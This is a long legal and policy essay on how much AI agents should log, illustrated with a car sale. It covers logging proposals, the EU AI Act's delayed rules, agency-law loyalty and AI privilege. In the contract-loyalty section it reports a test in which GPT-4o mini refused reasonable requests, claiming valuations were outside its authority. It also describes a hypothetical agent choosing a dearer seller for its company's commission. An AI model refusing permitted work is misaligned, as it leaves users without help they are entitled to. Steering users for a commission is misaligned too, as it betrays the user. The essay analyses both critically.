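### Reconstructing an agent's work

A buyer who suspects a human broker can question the broker under oath. If the buyer's lawyer asked an agent the same questions, its model would answer, but without a log the answer would not be based on any record of what the agent did.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that an agent working without a person's approval at each step may quickly take several consequential actions before anyone notices. The agent may also start other agents to do parts of the job, and each of those can malfunction separately. Some harms take years to appear. In the paper's example, a company has an agent find, interview and hire staff over a long period, and a bias in its choices may become visible only when someone compares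 the use of such agents across many companies.

AI agents can also keep detailed records with little effort. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that designers can have AI agents document their activities automatically, which human agents don't do. A car broker who wrote down every call and thought would have little time left to sell cars.

However, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) concede in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that an audit trail proves the order of events without proving that one event caused another. In the car sale, the log might show that the sentence about the gearbox disappeared just after the marketplace site rejected the listing as too long. The word limit would then be the likely reason, though the model might have dropped the sentence anyway. This is a modest weakness, because civil courts routinely work with likely reasons.

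The case for full logs is weaker because much of the evidence exists without them. In a dispute over an online sale, the buyer has the messages, the site has the listing and the bank has the payment record. Only the agent log shows what happened before the listing went up, which matters most when several parties could be at fault.

### Dividing the blame

The site's software may also be the reason the gearbox is missing from the listing, if the agent submitted the full text and the software cut off the end. The buyer sees the same listing in each case, but a court might treat a deliberate omission as the seller's fraud, a bad edit by the agent as a defect in the provider's product, and a truncated listing as the site's mistake. The drafts, the tool call and the site's reply would usually show what happened.

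Chan and colleagues also want companies that run tools, such as booking sites, to keep their own logs, which are better than the provider's for seeing what a tool did. The provider's logs are more useful for seeing how the tool affected the agent.

Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later judge unsuitable for the customer. To investigate, the bank has to find out which version of the model was running, which instructions and settings were active, who had approved them and whether anyone had made an emergency change. They write that in many organisations these details are scattered across engineers' tools, configuration files and email threads.

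The best part of the case for full logs is that they preserve evidence against the provider, which helps users as well as victims. A seller who has to compensate a buyer for the agent's mistake would need the log to have any chance of recovering the money from the provider. Because the provider is a possible defendant, letting it choose how much to record would let it limit the evidence against itself.

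### Proof for people who never chose the agent

The buyer never agreed to the provider's privacy settings, and neither did the other people who might be harmed by an agent's mistakes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the examples of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel and a workplace agent that sends a message in an employee's name. If a user and a provider can agree to keep no record, they can deprive others of evidence they may need.

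An opponent could reply that private sellers have long made deals over the telephone without recording them. The law doesn't make people document their conversations in case somebody later sues, and courts manage with testimony.

But testimony works in an ordinary sale because the seller knows what they said. When an agent is involved, an honest seller may not know why the sentence about the gearbox disappeared, so questioning the seller won't reveal the reason. This supports a duty to log what the agent did. The case for logging what the seller typed is weaker because the seller can testify about that, though a dishonest seller may lie, as in an ordinary sale.

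### How courts can limit abuse

American federal courts have several ways to keep a lawsuit over a gearbox from exposing unrelated parts of the seller's life. Under Rule 26, they decide whether a request for relevant records is proportionate by considering how much money is at stake, how important the records are to the dispute, which side has better access to them and whether the burden of producing them outweighs the likely benefit. A judge could therefore order the seller to produce the exchanges about the car but not those about the dentist.

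The same rule lets a judge issue a protective order to spare someone embarrassment, oppression or undue expense. The order might seal the log or allow only the buyer's lawyers to read it. At trial, a judge can also exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. A judge could sensibly exclude a line in the agent's notes that guesses at the seller's motives, for example.

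Chan and colleagues similarly propose that overseers who want records identifying a particular user should have to show a compelling need, get approval from an independent adjudicator, or both. A judge could be the adjudicator.

Somebody has to ask for these protections, which usually takes a lawyer, and the people whose chats were among the 20 million that OpenAI handed over had no lawyer in the case. Protective orders also mainly keep records away from outsiders, so they wouldn't stop the buyer's lawyer from reading "leave that out" to the jury.

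Supporters of full logs think a user's instructions to an agent deserve no more protection than a letter to a business partner. If a seller hid a defect, they think the jury should hear about it. The law professor Ira Robbins opposes a new privilege for AI conversations partly because it would keep relevant evidence from courts. People who accept the first three premises can still reject this one if they think instructions to an agent deserve more protection than such a letter.

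### What the main proposals would record

The people who have designed audit trails for AI mostly wanted to help overseers, and their plans vary widely in how much of a user's life they would record. After researchers, AI companies and government safety institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 to discuss AI safety, more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to guidance that treats auditability as one of ten principles for managing agents. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also includes logging rules.

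| Proposal or law | What the log would hold | Who would use it | How long | Use against the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chan and colleagues | Selected inputs and outputs, including tool use, reasoning and changes to memory, with more detail for riskier work | Investigators, researchers, regulators, tool companies and sometimes users | No fixed period, but possibly long after the agent stops running | Enforcers should be able to identify malicious users and hold them accountable |
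| Ojewale and colleagues | Model versions, settings, test results, approvals and incidents, with little of users' own text | The organisation's reviewers, outside auditors and regulators | No fixed period | Misuse of logs is an open question |
| Singapore guidance | Inputs, tool calls and their details, outputs, outcomes and reasoning | Authorised parties, incident responders and users | No period given | Not covered |
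| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Events that help people spot risks and monitor the system | Providers, organisations that use the system, and regulators | At least six months, with exceptions | Not covered |

The Singapore guidance comes closest to describing the log that supporters of this position need. It recommends that developers record how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information affected its decisions. Such a log would include the remark about the gearbox, each draft and any bad idea that the agent considered and dropped. If the agent considered rounding down the mileage in its reasoning text and then rejected the idea, the buyer's lawyer could still quote that passage in court. The guidance also recommends giving users a way to inspect what the agent did for them, and it warns that logs can attract attackers because they hold sensitive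 inputs.

Ojewale and colleagues propose a different record, which covers a model's path through an organisation, from the choice of training data to the release and any later repairs, including who authorised each step. They would link the entries with hashes so that auditors could detect later changes. They advise organisations to prefer metadata to raw text, and their demonstration software stores a hash of each request and reply, with a short preview that the software can black out by default. The buyer could learn from this record which version of the model wrote the listing and who approved that version, but not what the seller typed. The seller's words might still survive, because the plan allows the record to point to fuller internal logs with tighter access controls.

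In 2024, Chan and colleagues described several logging options but did not call for anyone to adopt them immediately. The options range from a provider keeping only summaries or samples to a regulator requiring a record of everything an agent does in a high-risk setting. Chan and colleagues also described real-time monitoring, in which software checks an agent's actions as they happen and needs no stored log. It catches clear rule violations but can't help with a harm that nobody recognised at the time.

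They are the only ones in the table to say plainly that logs should help enforcers act against users, and they mean malicious users, such as scammers. None of the proposals covers an ordinary seller whose buyer wants to show the log to a jury. Courts could order the logs from these plans handed over, but mostly because nobody addressed the point and ordinary discovery rules apply by default.

### The EU's logging rules

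Article 12 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people notice when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and events that help the provider and the organisations using the system to monitor it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the logs must at least record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. Providers of other systems have room to decide which events matter, and could arguably comply without keeping a user's exact words.

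Article 19 of the EU AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on "deployers", the people and organisations that use a system under their own authority. In both articles, six months is a default minimum that other EU or national law, especially data-protection law, can override. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act still leaves EU privacy law in force.

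Keeping logs for six months would be enough for the buyer who found the fault after two weeks and complained promptly, but it may be too short for harm that takes longer to appear. Germany's ordinary time limit for civil claims is three years, so a provider that deleted its logs as soon as the rules allowed could destroy the evidence long before a claimant had to sue.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for the rest. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

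Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply will be exempt unless their designs later change significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Providers update agents constantly, so the exemption may not last long for any one product, but it is unclear how big an update has to be to end it.

The December 2027 date applies to AI for uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These uses fall into eight areas, which Addleshaw Goddard lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education and vocational training, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The August 2028 date applies to AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU product laws, if the product needs an outside safety assessment.

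A consumer's agent that sells a car, books a flight and moves a dentist's appointment doesn't fit any of these categories, so on a straightforward reading, the logging duties don't apply to it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) complicate that reading. Under the draft, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's advertising promotes them. A provider that advertises a personal agent as able to handle any task could therefore have a high-risk system, because a user might well ask it to rank applicants for a nanny's job, and recruitment falls under employment, one of the high-risk areas.

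The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts. The rules very probably do not cover a narrow shopping agent. Whether they cover a broad personal agent is uncertain and may depend on how its provider markets it.

If the rules did cover such an agent, its user would still have no duty to keep logs, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. The provider would have to keep them. A car dealer who used the same agent for business would count as a deployer and have to keep any logs the dealer controlled.

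The logging articles make it more likely that a log exists, but they don't give the buyer a right to see it. National law decides whether a court can order someone to produce it.

### Why keeping everything may not be enough

Shi and DiFranzo challenge the assumption that more records lead to more accountability. They examined 63 public documents about AI agents, all from 2020 or later. Research papers made up 46 of these, and the other 17 included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They chose documents that describe in detail how agents run, so the set isn't representative. One main coder recorded whether each document described certain functions clearly, partly or not at all.

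| Function | Clearly described | Partly described |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 |
| Monitoring, or traces of what the agent did | 37 | 23 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| A check by something independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 |
| A way for someone to challenge the action | 1 | 28 |

Effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 of the 63 documents, but the documents rarely explained how those people would find out what had happened or get it corrected. The pattern was similar in the research papers and the other documents. The only clear description of how to challenge an action came from general work on AI design, not from a document about a running agent.

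Shi and DiFranzo argue that a system can be easy to observe and still give nobody a way to hold it to account, a gap that "is not solved by retaining everything". A booking log may show that a ticket was bought but not whether the traveller saw the final fare first. If an agent cancels an airline passenger's booking, the passenger may have no way of knowing that an agent was involved, and so wouldn't know there was a log to demand.

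The counts are weaker evidence than the argument. They describe documents, not the logs of working agents or outcomes for people who were harmed, so the study doesn't test whether fuller logs improve people's chances of compensation. Research papers on agents naturally spend more time on tools than on complaints procedures, and companies may have controls that they don't publish. The study also had no second coder, so we don't know how often another reader would have judged a document differently.

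Still, the argument is persuasive, and supporters of full logs could accept most of it. A court order is one way to challenge what an agent did, and a lawsuit can end in compensation. But if the buyer wants to prove that the seller approved the omission, thousands of lines of reasoning text are less useful than one reliable record of what was on the screen when the seller tapped "post". Shi and DiFranzo would have the log connect the user's permission to the action, and the action to a way to complain about it. Different people would see different parts of the log, and outsiders would see only the actions that affected them. Providers would set retention periods by type of action and preserve selected records once a dispute began.

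### Logs kept for safety and used for everything else

Critics of full logs worry that records kept to check an agent will end up being used by anyone who wants information about its user. Google's location histories, for example, began as a feature for customers and became a target for geofence warrants. Under the EU's amended AI Act, national bodies that enforce fundamental rights law, such as bans on discrimination, can obtain information kept under the Act when their work requires it. That information would probably include logs. Enforcing such laws might be a very good use of them, but it goes beyond checking whether an agent works safely.

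The people who propose logs also worry about surveillance. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over enough of a person's activities, information about the agents may amount to information about the person. Governments and companies could also find it easier to watch agents than people, because so much of the agents' activity passes through one provider. Ojewale and colleagues caution against using logs as an excuse to surveil workers or users.

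Supporters of full logs can reply that courts have long relied on records that people made for other reasons, such as bank statements. They can add that deletion rules meant to keep logs from a user's opponents don't restrain the provider, which may study the user's data for its own purposes and discard it before an injured person can ask for it. On this view, it is better to protect users by controlling who reads the log and recording each time someone does, as Ojewale and colleagues suggest.

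In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), a customer who disputed a building company's bill wanted the company's electronic register of workers on its site as evidence of the hours worked. Swedish law required the company to keep the register so that tax inspectors could check for undeclared labour. The EU's Court of Justice allowed the new use but held that the national judge must weigh the workers' interests and consider whether less personal data would be enough.

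The reply is convincing when a judge decides who can see the log, but people can often get it without going to court. An employer may own the account that the agent uses, a spouse may know the password, and an insurer could offer a discount to customers who share their logs. Protective orders don't stop thieves either. All of these people can learn more from a fuller log, and they have more time to get it if it is kept longer.

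Full logs also serve purposes that require different records. Chan and colleagues want long retention so that researchers can detect slow harms across many agents, but researchers can often work with totals or with records that don't identify users. To sue, the buyer needs a log that identifies the seller, but only the part about the car, and only until the deadline for suing passes.

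## The case that an agent owes its user loyalty and should record less

The buyer of the car needs only a small part of what the agent recorded, and people who want agents to record less doubt that the rest should exist. They argue that someone who acts for another person must not work against that person, and that keeping a detailed file that opponents can obtain does so. They conclude that an agent should record only what the task and the user need.

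The argument combines the law on human agents with proposals to make technology companies loyal to their users. Those proposals contain little about logs that a court orders a company to hand over, so applying them here takes extra steps of reasoning, not all of which are sound.

The argument is appealing because the seller mentioned the gearbox to an agent that needed to know the car's condition to sell it, and the agent, unlike a human broker, stored the remark word for word.

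### What the law asks of human agents

American agency law comes mostly from court decisions, which the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) condenses into numbered rules. Courts don't have to follow the Restatement, but they often do. Under section 1.01, agency arises when two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. Section 8.01 requires the agent to act "loyally for the principal's benefit" in everything connected with that work.

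In *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, DeMott, a Duke University law professor who was the Restatement's lead drafter, describes four narrower duties of loyalty. An agent must not take benefits from outsiders through the job, deal with the principal on an opposing party's behalf, compete with the principal, or misuse the principal's property or confidential information. The rule on confidential information, section 8.05, matters most for logs. It forbids an agent to use or communicate such information for the agent's own purposes or a third party's, even after the job ends.

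A broker would breach that duty by selling the seller's remark about the gearbox to the buyer's lawyer, but not by answering the lawyer's questions under a subpoena. Ordinary brokers have no privilege, so the buyer could make the broker testify about what the seller said. Lawyers can usually refuse to repeat what a client told them, but that is because the law gives their clients a privilege, not because lawyers owe more loyalty than brokers do.

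Some statutes that require an agent's loyalty also require disclosure when a court orders it. The Maine Legislature's *Agent's duties* covers agents who manage another person's (the principal's) affairs under a power of attorney. Unless that document says otherwise, the agent must act loyally and need not disclose the principal's transactions unless a court orders it or the request comes from the principal or a short list of others, such as a guardian or an agency that protects the principal's welfare. Wyoming has the same clause on disclosure, according to the legal website Counsel Stack.

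Agency law can even count an agent's knowledge against the principal. DeMott explains that the law treats a principal as knowing facts that the agent learned and that matter to the agent's duties. If a mechanic had told the broker about the gearbox, a court might treat the seller as knowing about it too.

An agent must not choose to work against its principal, but loyalty does not exempt anyone from a court order. A user who wants that exemption for an AI agent's log is asking for a legal privilege, which requires a separate argument.

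### Whether keeping a file is disloyal

A log does nothing to the user while it sits on a server, so one could argue that storing it is no more disloyal than having a good memory.

An example in *Disloyal Agents* (DeMott, 2007) suggests that an agent can be disloyal without causing a loss. An investment manager secretly borrows from a client's account and replaces the money with interest before the client is due a statement. The client loses no money, just as with a manager who borrows nothing, but the borrower has made the client bear a risk without asking. Agency law treats this as disloyal, and the client doesn't have to prove a loss to have a claim.

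A provider that stores the gearbox remark for years to improve its models does something similar, because it benefits from the data while the user bears the risk that a buyer, a thief or the police will get it. But the comparison works only when the provider keeps the record for its own purposes. A log that lets the user correct a wrong booking serves the user, so it is more like a bank statement than a secret loan.

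Whether a log is disloyal therefore depends mostly on why the provider keeps it, and one log can serve several purposes. A loyal provider would keep what the user needs and ask permission to keep anything else. Under section 8.06 of the Restatement, a human agent who asks permission for an otherwise disloyal act must act in good faith and disclose the facts that would affect the principal's decision. The permission must cover a specific act, or a type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the work. DeMott notes that open-ended advance consent doesn't count.

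By that standard, accepting a long set of terms at sign-up is poor consent to years of storage. A better notice would tell the user, before the sale, how long the provider will keep the conversation and that a court could order its release. No current rule of agency law clearly requires AI providers to give such notice, since courts don't generally treat providers as their users' agents.

### The duty to keep accounts

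An agent that recorded nothing would also fail its user. Section 8.12 of the Restatement, as DeMott summarises it, requires an agent to keep accounts of the money and other property it receives or pays out for the principal, and to show the principal those accounts. In *Matter of Djeljaj* (2012), a New York court noted that not every agent has this duty, but an agent who receives money or other things for a principal does. Maine's statute requires agents to record all receipts, payments and transactions unless the power of attorney says otherwise. If the principal asks for the record, the agent has 30 days to supply it or explain in writing why it will take up to 30 days more.

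These rules support keeping a log written for the user. The car seller should be able to see what the buyer paid, where the money went and what the agent promised. Users who can see only what the app displays may not get that information.

A human agent must also report mistakes and misconduct to the principal. DeMott describes a stockbroker at Merrill Lynch who bought more stock options than a customer had ordered. The broker admitted this and offered the customer a choice between selling the options and sending more money to keep them. A federal appeals court held that the broker should also have told the customer about the right to reject the unauthorised purchases. In an English case, a sales director secretly tried to take his employer's main supplier for his own company. The Court of Appeal held that he breached his duty a second time by not telling his employer. DeMott explains that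 principals should not have to watch their agents constantly to keep their rights against them.

A loyal human broker who accidentally cut the gearbox from the listing would therefore have to tell the seller. An AI agent may not recognize the cut as a mistake, so the seller needs the earlier drafts to discover it, which means the log must hold much more than a list of payments. A log is still second best, because the seller has to go looking for the problem. A notice above the "post" button that the new version no longer mentions the gearbox would help an honest seller more than any archive.

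### What a leaner log would keep

These duties give a rough idea of what a loyal agent might retain from each layer of the log, though nobody wrote them for software.

| Layer | Closest duty of a human agent | What a lean log might keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Follow lawful instructions, with no general duty to transcribe them | Spending limits and other permissions, but the user's exact words only until the task ends |
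| Reasoning text | None | Nothing after the task ends |
| Tool calls and results | Account for money and property, and report mistakes | Payments, messages sent, the listing and its earlier drafts |
| Approvals | Stay within the authority given | What the screen showed and what the user accepted |
| Metadata | None | Times and the model version |

If the agent mentioned the gearbox in its first draft and dropped it from a later one, this log would protect an honest seller about as well as a full log, because the drafts would show where the sentence disappeared. If a dishonest seller typed "leave that out" before the first draft, no draft would mention the gearbox, and the buyer would have to prove what the seller knew another way, perhaps with a garage invoice.

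The lean log fails a seller who told the agent about the gearbox fault if the agent never included it in a draft. This honest seller's log looks exactly like the dishonest seller's, because the provider deleted the seller's remark, the only proof of honesty, to protect the user.

The main weakness of the rule that an agent should record only what the user needs is that those needs depend on disputes nobody has foreseen. The provider could reduce the problem by giving the user a full copy of the log and then deleting its own. In a dispute over a sale, an honest seller who had used the agent and kept the copy could produce it. The buyer could demand it too, but only from the seller, who would know about the demand and could object. However, many users would lose the file or never save it, and a dishonest seller could delete it before any dispute arose.

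### Information fiduciaries

The idea that technology companies should owe their users loyalty is older than AI agents. Jack Balkin, a professor at Yale Law School, developed it in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, is legally required to put another person's interests first. Balkin argued that people have to trust online companies with sensitive information, much as clients have to trust professionals, and can't see what the companies do with it. He concluded that the companies should owe their users similar but more limited duties not to use that information against them.

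In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen replied that a company funded by targeted advertising makes money by collecting data and holding people's attention, which often hurts its users. Its directors also owe duties to the company and its shareholders, so they can't simply put users first. Khan and Pozen feared that a vague promise of loyalty would draw attention away from stronger measures, such as breaking up companies or restricting their business models.

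A provider that charges a monthly fee has less reason to betray its users than one that sells advertising. But any provider could also become a defendant, so a loyalty rule should not let it decide what to leave out of the log.

In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed that companies should not process data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Their *Legislating Data Loyalty* (2022) adds more specific duties, including one on collecting data and one on giving outsiders access to people and their data. A provider could meet the duty on outsiders by refusing informal requests for a user's log. But it could not refuse a valid court order, so loyalty would also have to limit what it stores.

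### Proposals for loyal AI agents

Recent proposals apply the duty of loyalty to AI agents, but they mostly address secret commissions. Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $450 and for $425, and chooses the $450 offer because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The price is within the user's budget, so the user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

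Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to be loyal to their users except where that would break the law. They also want agents to disclose whom they work for, because agency law protects outsiders as well as principals. If principals could keep the profits from an agent's deals and reject the losses, they argue, nobody would trust agents enough to trade with them. The buyer of the car is one of those outsiders. Riedl and Desai discuss how an agent behaves during a deal and don't propose a rule for its records afterwards, but their account of agency law makes it hard to use their argument for loyalty while ignoring the buyer's interests.

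In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose placing the duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. They doubt that judges would impose the duty under existing agency law, partly because that law treats software as an instrument of its user, so they ask Congress to impose it, starting with fields such as health care and finance. They answer objections like Khan and Pozen's by arguing that companies in those fields already owe duties to patients and clients that sometimes override their duties to shareholders.

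Their proposal would impose four main obligations. Companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence an agent, and could not let the agent steer users towards their own products against the users' interests. They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use. And they would need the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

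The brief also calls for a privacy law that limits an agent to the data and access it needs for an instruction. Logs would then hold less, because an agent that can't open the user's medical files can't copy them into a log. But Genasci Smith and colleagues want more evidence of who is responsible for an agent's actions. They complain that agents now log in as their users, which leaves courts "without a record tying harmful action to the responsible party". They propose credentials that show a shop or a bank who the user is, which company runs the agent and what the user has authorised. They don't discuss what should happen when the responsible party is the user.

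In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed a bill with a similar aim, the AI AGENT Act. It would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, and bar them from using agents to benefit themselves in ways that harm the user. As of August, it was still a discussion draft.

### Writing loyalty into a contract

A provider could promise loyalty by contract without waiting for Congress. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted duties of loyalty. The terms mostly warn users not to rely on the output and limit the companies' liability. Greenwood proposes a contract that spells out duties of loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure and limits data use. In a separate file, the user would set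 spending limits and list approved shops.

Greenwood then tested whether GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, would follow such a contract in 47 written scenarios. A larger OpenAI model graded the answers. GPT-4o mini passed 33 of the 40 scenarios about consumers and all seven about businesses.

All seven failures were refusals of reasonable requests. The model refused to recommend a restaurant. It also refused to give the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic, replying that valuations were outside its authority, though the contract limited only its purchases. An agent this cautious would be useless to someone trying to sell a car.

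The passes are weaker evidence than they appear. Only three scenarios tested whether a commission would sway the model's advice, and it passed all three. It also passed all 47 checks on whether the user had a chance to confirm or correct a transaction, but in some of these the model had refused, so there was nothing to confirm. The model answered in text and bought nothing, so the test is weak evidence of how today's agents behave with real accounts and money. The scenario types that Greenwood describes cover commissions, spending limits, website rules and keeping data to a minimum, but not a subpoena for the user's log.

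In legal work, contracts can affect who sees a log. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court held that lawyer-client privilege could cover a client's conversations with an accountant who was helping the lawyer give legal advice. For this reason, companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firms' confidential agents, and Greenwood suggests that AI providers could sell similar terms to anyone.

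Those terms would not give the car seller a privilege, because no lawyer was involved in the sale. They could still require the provider to delete the conversation after a month, warn the seller about a subpoena and object to the subpoena if it was too broad. These promises are useful, but they bind only the provider, not the buyer or the judge.

### A user who cheats someone

If the seller typed "leave that out" to trick the buyer, a human broker would have no duty to obey. Section 8.09 of the Restatement requires agents to follow only lawful instructions, and a broker who knowingly joined a fraud could also be liable to the buyer. Riedl and Desai write that a principal's authority "never supersedes the law". A loyal AI agent should refuse to write the misleading listing.

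Whether the agent should keep the instruction is a separate question. If it deleted the words because it saw they were damaging, it would be helping to hide a fraud. But saving conversations only when it suspected its user would make it an informer, and it would sometimes be wrong, since "leave that out" might refer to the spare tyres. A log that records less is defensible only if the provider sets a deletion schedule in advance and applies it to everyone, whatever they typed, as companies already do with old emails.

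Such a schedule would protect some cheats, as unrecorded telephone deals always have. But a large fraud used to require helpers, who could testify, whereas an AI agent can write a thousand false listings without involving anyone else. Riedl and Desai describe another trick, in which a user has an agent make deals without revealing who it works for, then backs out of the ones that go badly.

The most serious objection to recording very little seems to be that it gives the user more secrecy than agency law ever gave a principal. The law could demand loyalty from human agents partly because they could still be called as witnesses. An AI agent that records very little leaves neither a witness nor much of a record. A log of what the agent sent to outsiders, what money moved and what the user approved would restore part of what a witness could have supplied, and it would not need to include everything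 the user said.

### An employee whose employer owns the log

Suppose the seller is a salesperson at a car dealership that supplies the agent. The salesperson types the instructions, but the dealership pays for the account and owns the log, so it is no longer obvious which of them the agent owes loyalty to.

The closest human comparison is an assistant whom the dealership hires and assigns to the salesperson. The two would be what DeMott calls "coagents", agents who share a principal. The assistant would take instructions from the salesperson but owe loyalty to the dealership, which would normally own the assistant's notes. By this analogy, the dealership may keep a full log of the work, and loyalty is no reason to record less about the salesperson.

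The buyer would probably sue the dealership directly, because under section 7.07 of the Restatement an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The dealership also controls the log, much as Detroit controlled the text messages that its pager company stored, so the salesperson may have no say in whether the dealership hands the log over.

The salesperson has more to worry about if the dealership tries to shift the blame. Suppose the instruction read "manager says leave the gearbox out". The log would then be the salesperson's best evidence, but it would belong to the dealership, which would have the most to gain from losing it. A salesperson who had since left the company might be unable to open it. This employee needs a fuller log and the right to a copy.

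But people also use work tools for private matters. The salesperson might ask the agent to move a medical appointment, draft a complaint about the manager or prepare a request for a pay rise. American employers can generally monitor what staff do on company systems, especially if they have warned staff about it. For these tasks, the case for recording less is as strong as it is for any consumer.

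The pay rise is the hardest of these, because the agent would be helping the employee negotiate with the company that supplies the agent. Section 8.06 requires a human agent who acts for both sides of a transaction to tell each side so, to deal fairly with both and to disclose facts that would reasonably affect their decisions. An employee would want to know whether the manager can read the draft. The dealership could meet that standard by showing on the screen who can read the log, and by either storing personal tasks separately for a short time or not allowing them.

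The proposals for loyal agents offer employees little help. Genasci Smith and colleagues concentrate on consumers, and Greenwood's business scenarios treat the business as the principal. Until an employer promises better protection in writing, an employee with a complaint about a manager is better off using a personal account on a personal device.

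## The case for keeping the log but barring some uses of it in court

Deleting the seller's remark about the gearbox protects a dishonest seller but can leave an honest one without proof. Some people would therefore keep the record and limit what courts can do with it. Legislators or judges could create a new privilege for conversations with AI. Judges could decide that existing privileges, mainly attorney-client privilege, already cover some of these conversations. A use restriction could instead let overseers read the log but bar the user's opponents from using it as evidence.

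A privilege usually keeps a communication from everyone outside the confidential relationship, including regulators. That is a serious drawback for agent logs, because the main reason to keep them is to let overseers check the agent.

### A new privilege for AI conversations

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X on 5 June 2025 that "talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". About three weeks earlier, a court had ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. Roth and Wexler, in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, cite the post as a proposal for a new "AI privilege". OpenAI had an interest in such a privilege because it was fighting demands for its users' chats.

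Arizona legislators tried to write such a privilege into law. The one operative sentence of the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) made communication with an AI privileged wherever asking a human professional for the same advice would have been. The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026) lists the state's existing privileges for conversations with lawyers, doctors, clergy and behavioural health professionals.

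The bill's sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, argued that people get the best legal or medical advice only if they can reveal everything, including what they did wrong. He wanted courts to work out the details because AI changes too fast for a part-time legislature, Sievers (2026) reports in *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace*. The House passed the bill 53 to 4 on 23 February 2026. A Senate committee held it without a vote on 11 March, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead as of 14 June.

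The bill would have done little for the car seller, because conversations with ordinary brokers are not privileged. It might have covered a question about whether the law required the seller to mention the gearbox, since people ask lawyers that. It had no explicit exception for fraud, though a judge could have denied privilege to a client planning a fraud by reasoning that the client would have had none with a human lawyer either. The bill would not have applied in federal criminal cases, where federal law determines what is privileged.

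Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, opposes any general privilege of this kind, arguing that recognised privileges share four elements that AI conversations lack:

1. a trusting relationship between human beings;
2. an enforceable duty on the recipient to keep the secret;
3. a communication made for the purpose that the privilege protects, such as getting legal advice;
4. a public interest strong enough to outweigh the lost evidence.

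A lawyer can lose the right to practise for betraying a client, while an AI provider can often just change its terms of service. Robbins also points out that the Supreme Court recognised a psychotherapy privilege in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) only after nearly every state had done so and clinicians agreed that treatment depended on confidentiality. Robbins finds no comparable evidence that people need a privilege to benefit from AI.

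Supporters of a privilege can answer that a statute could impose a duty of secrecy on providers and penalize breaches, and that the public-interest case would be stronger if evidence showed people were holding back from AI for fear of exposure. The objection about human relationships is harder to answer, unless one thinks the law should protect people who confide, no matter who or what is listening. For agents, Robbins's most damaging objection is that a blanket privilege would hide from regulators the interactions they need to examine to keep AI systems safe.

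### United States v. Heppner

Most of the argument about existing privileges concerns one criminal case. In October 2025, a grand jury charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. FBI agents searched his home under a warrant and seized papers and devices, including about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

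Heppner had created the documents with Claude in 2025, after he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation. They set out a possible defence strategy and factual and legal arguments he might make. Some of the information he typed in came from his lawyers, and he later shared the results with them, but they had not told him to use Claude. Prosecutors agreed not to inspect the documents until a judge decided whether they were privileged.

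Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the prosecutors in *United States v. Heppner* on 10 February 2026 and gave his reasons a week later (Rakoff, 2026). He believed that no American court had answered the question before. Lawyer-client privilege covers communications that are confidential, between a client and a lawyer, and made to get or give legal advice. Rakoff found that the documents failed at least two of these three requirements, and perhaps all of them.

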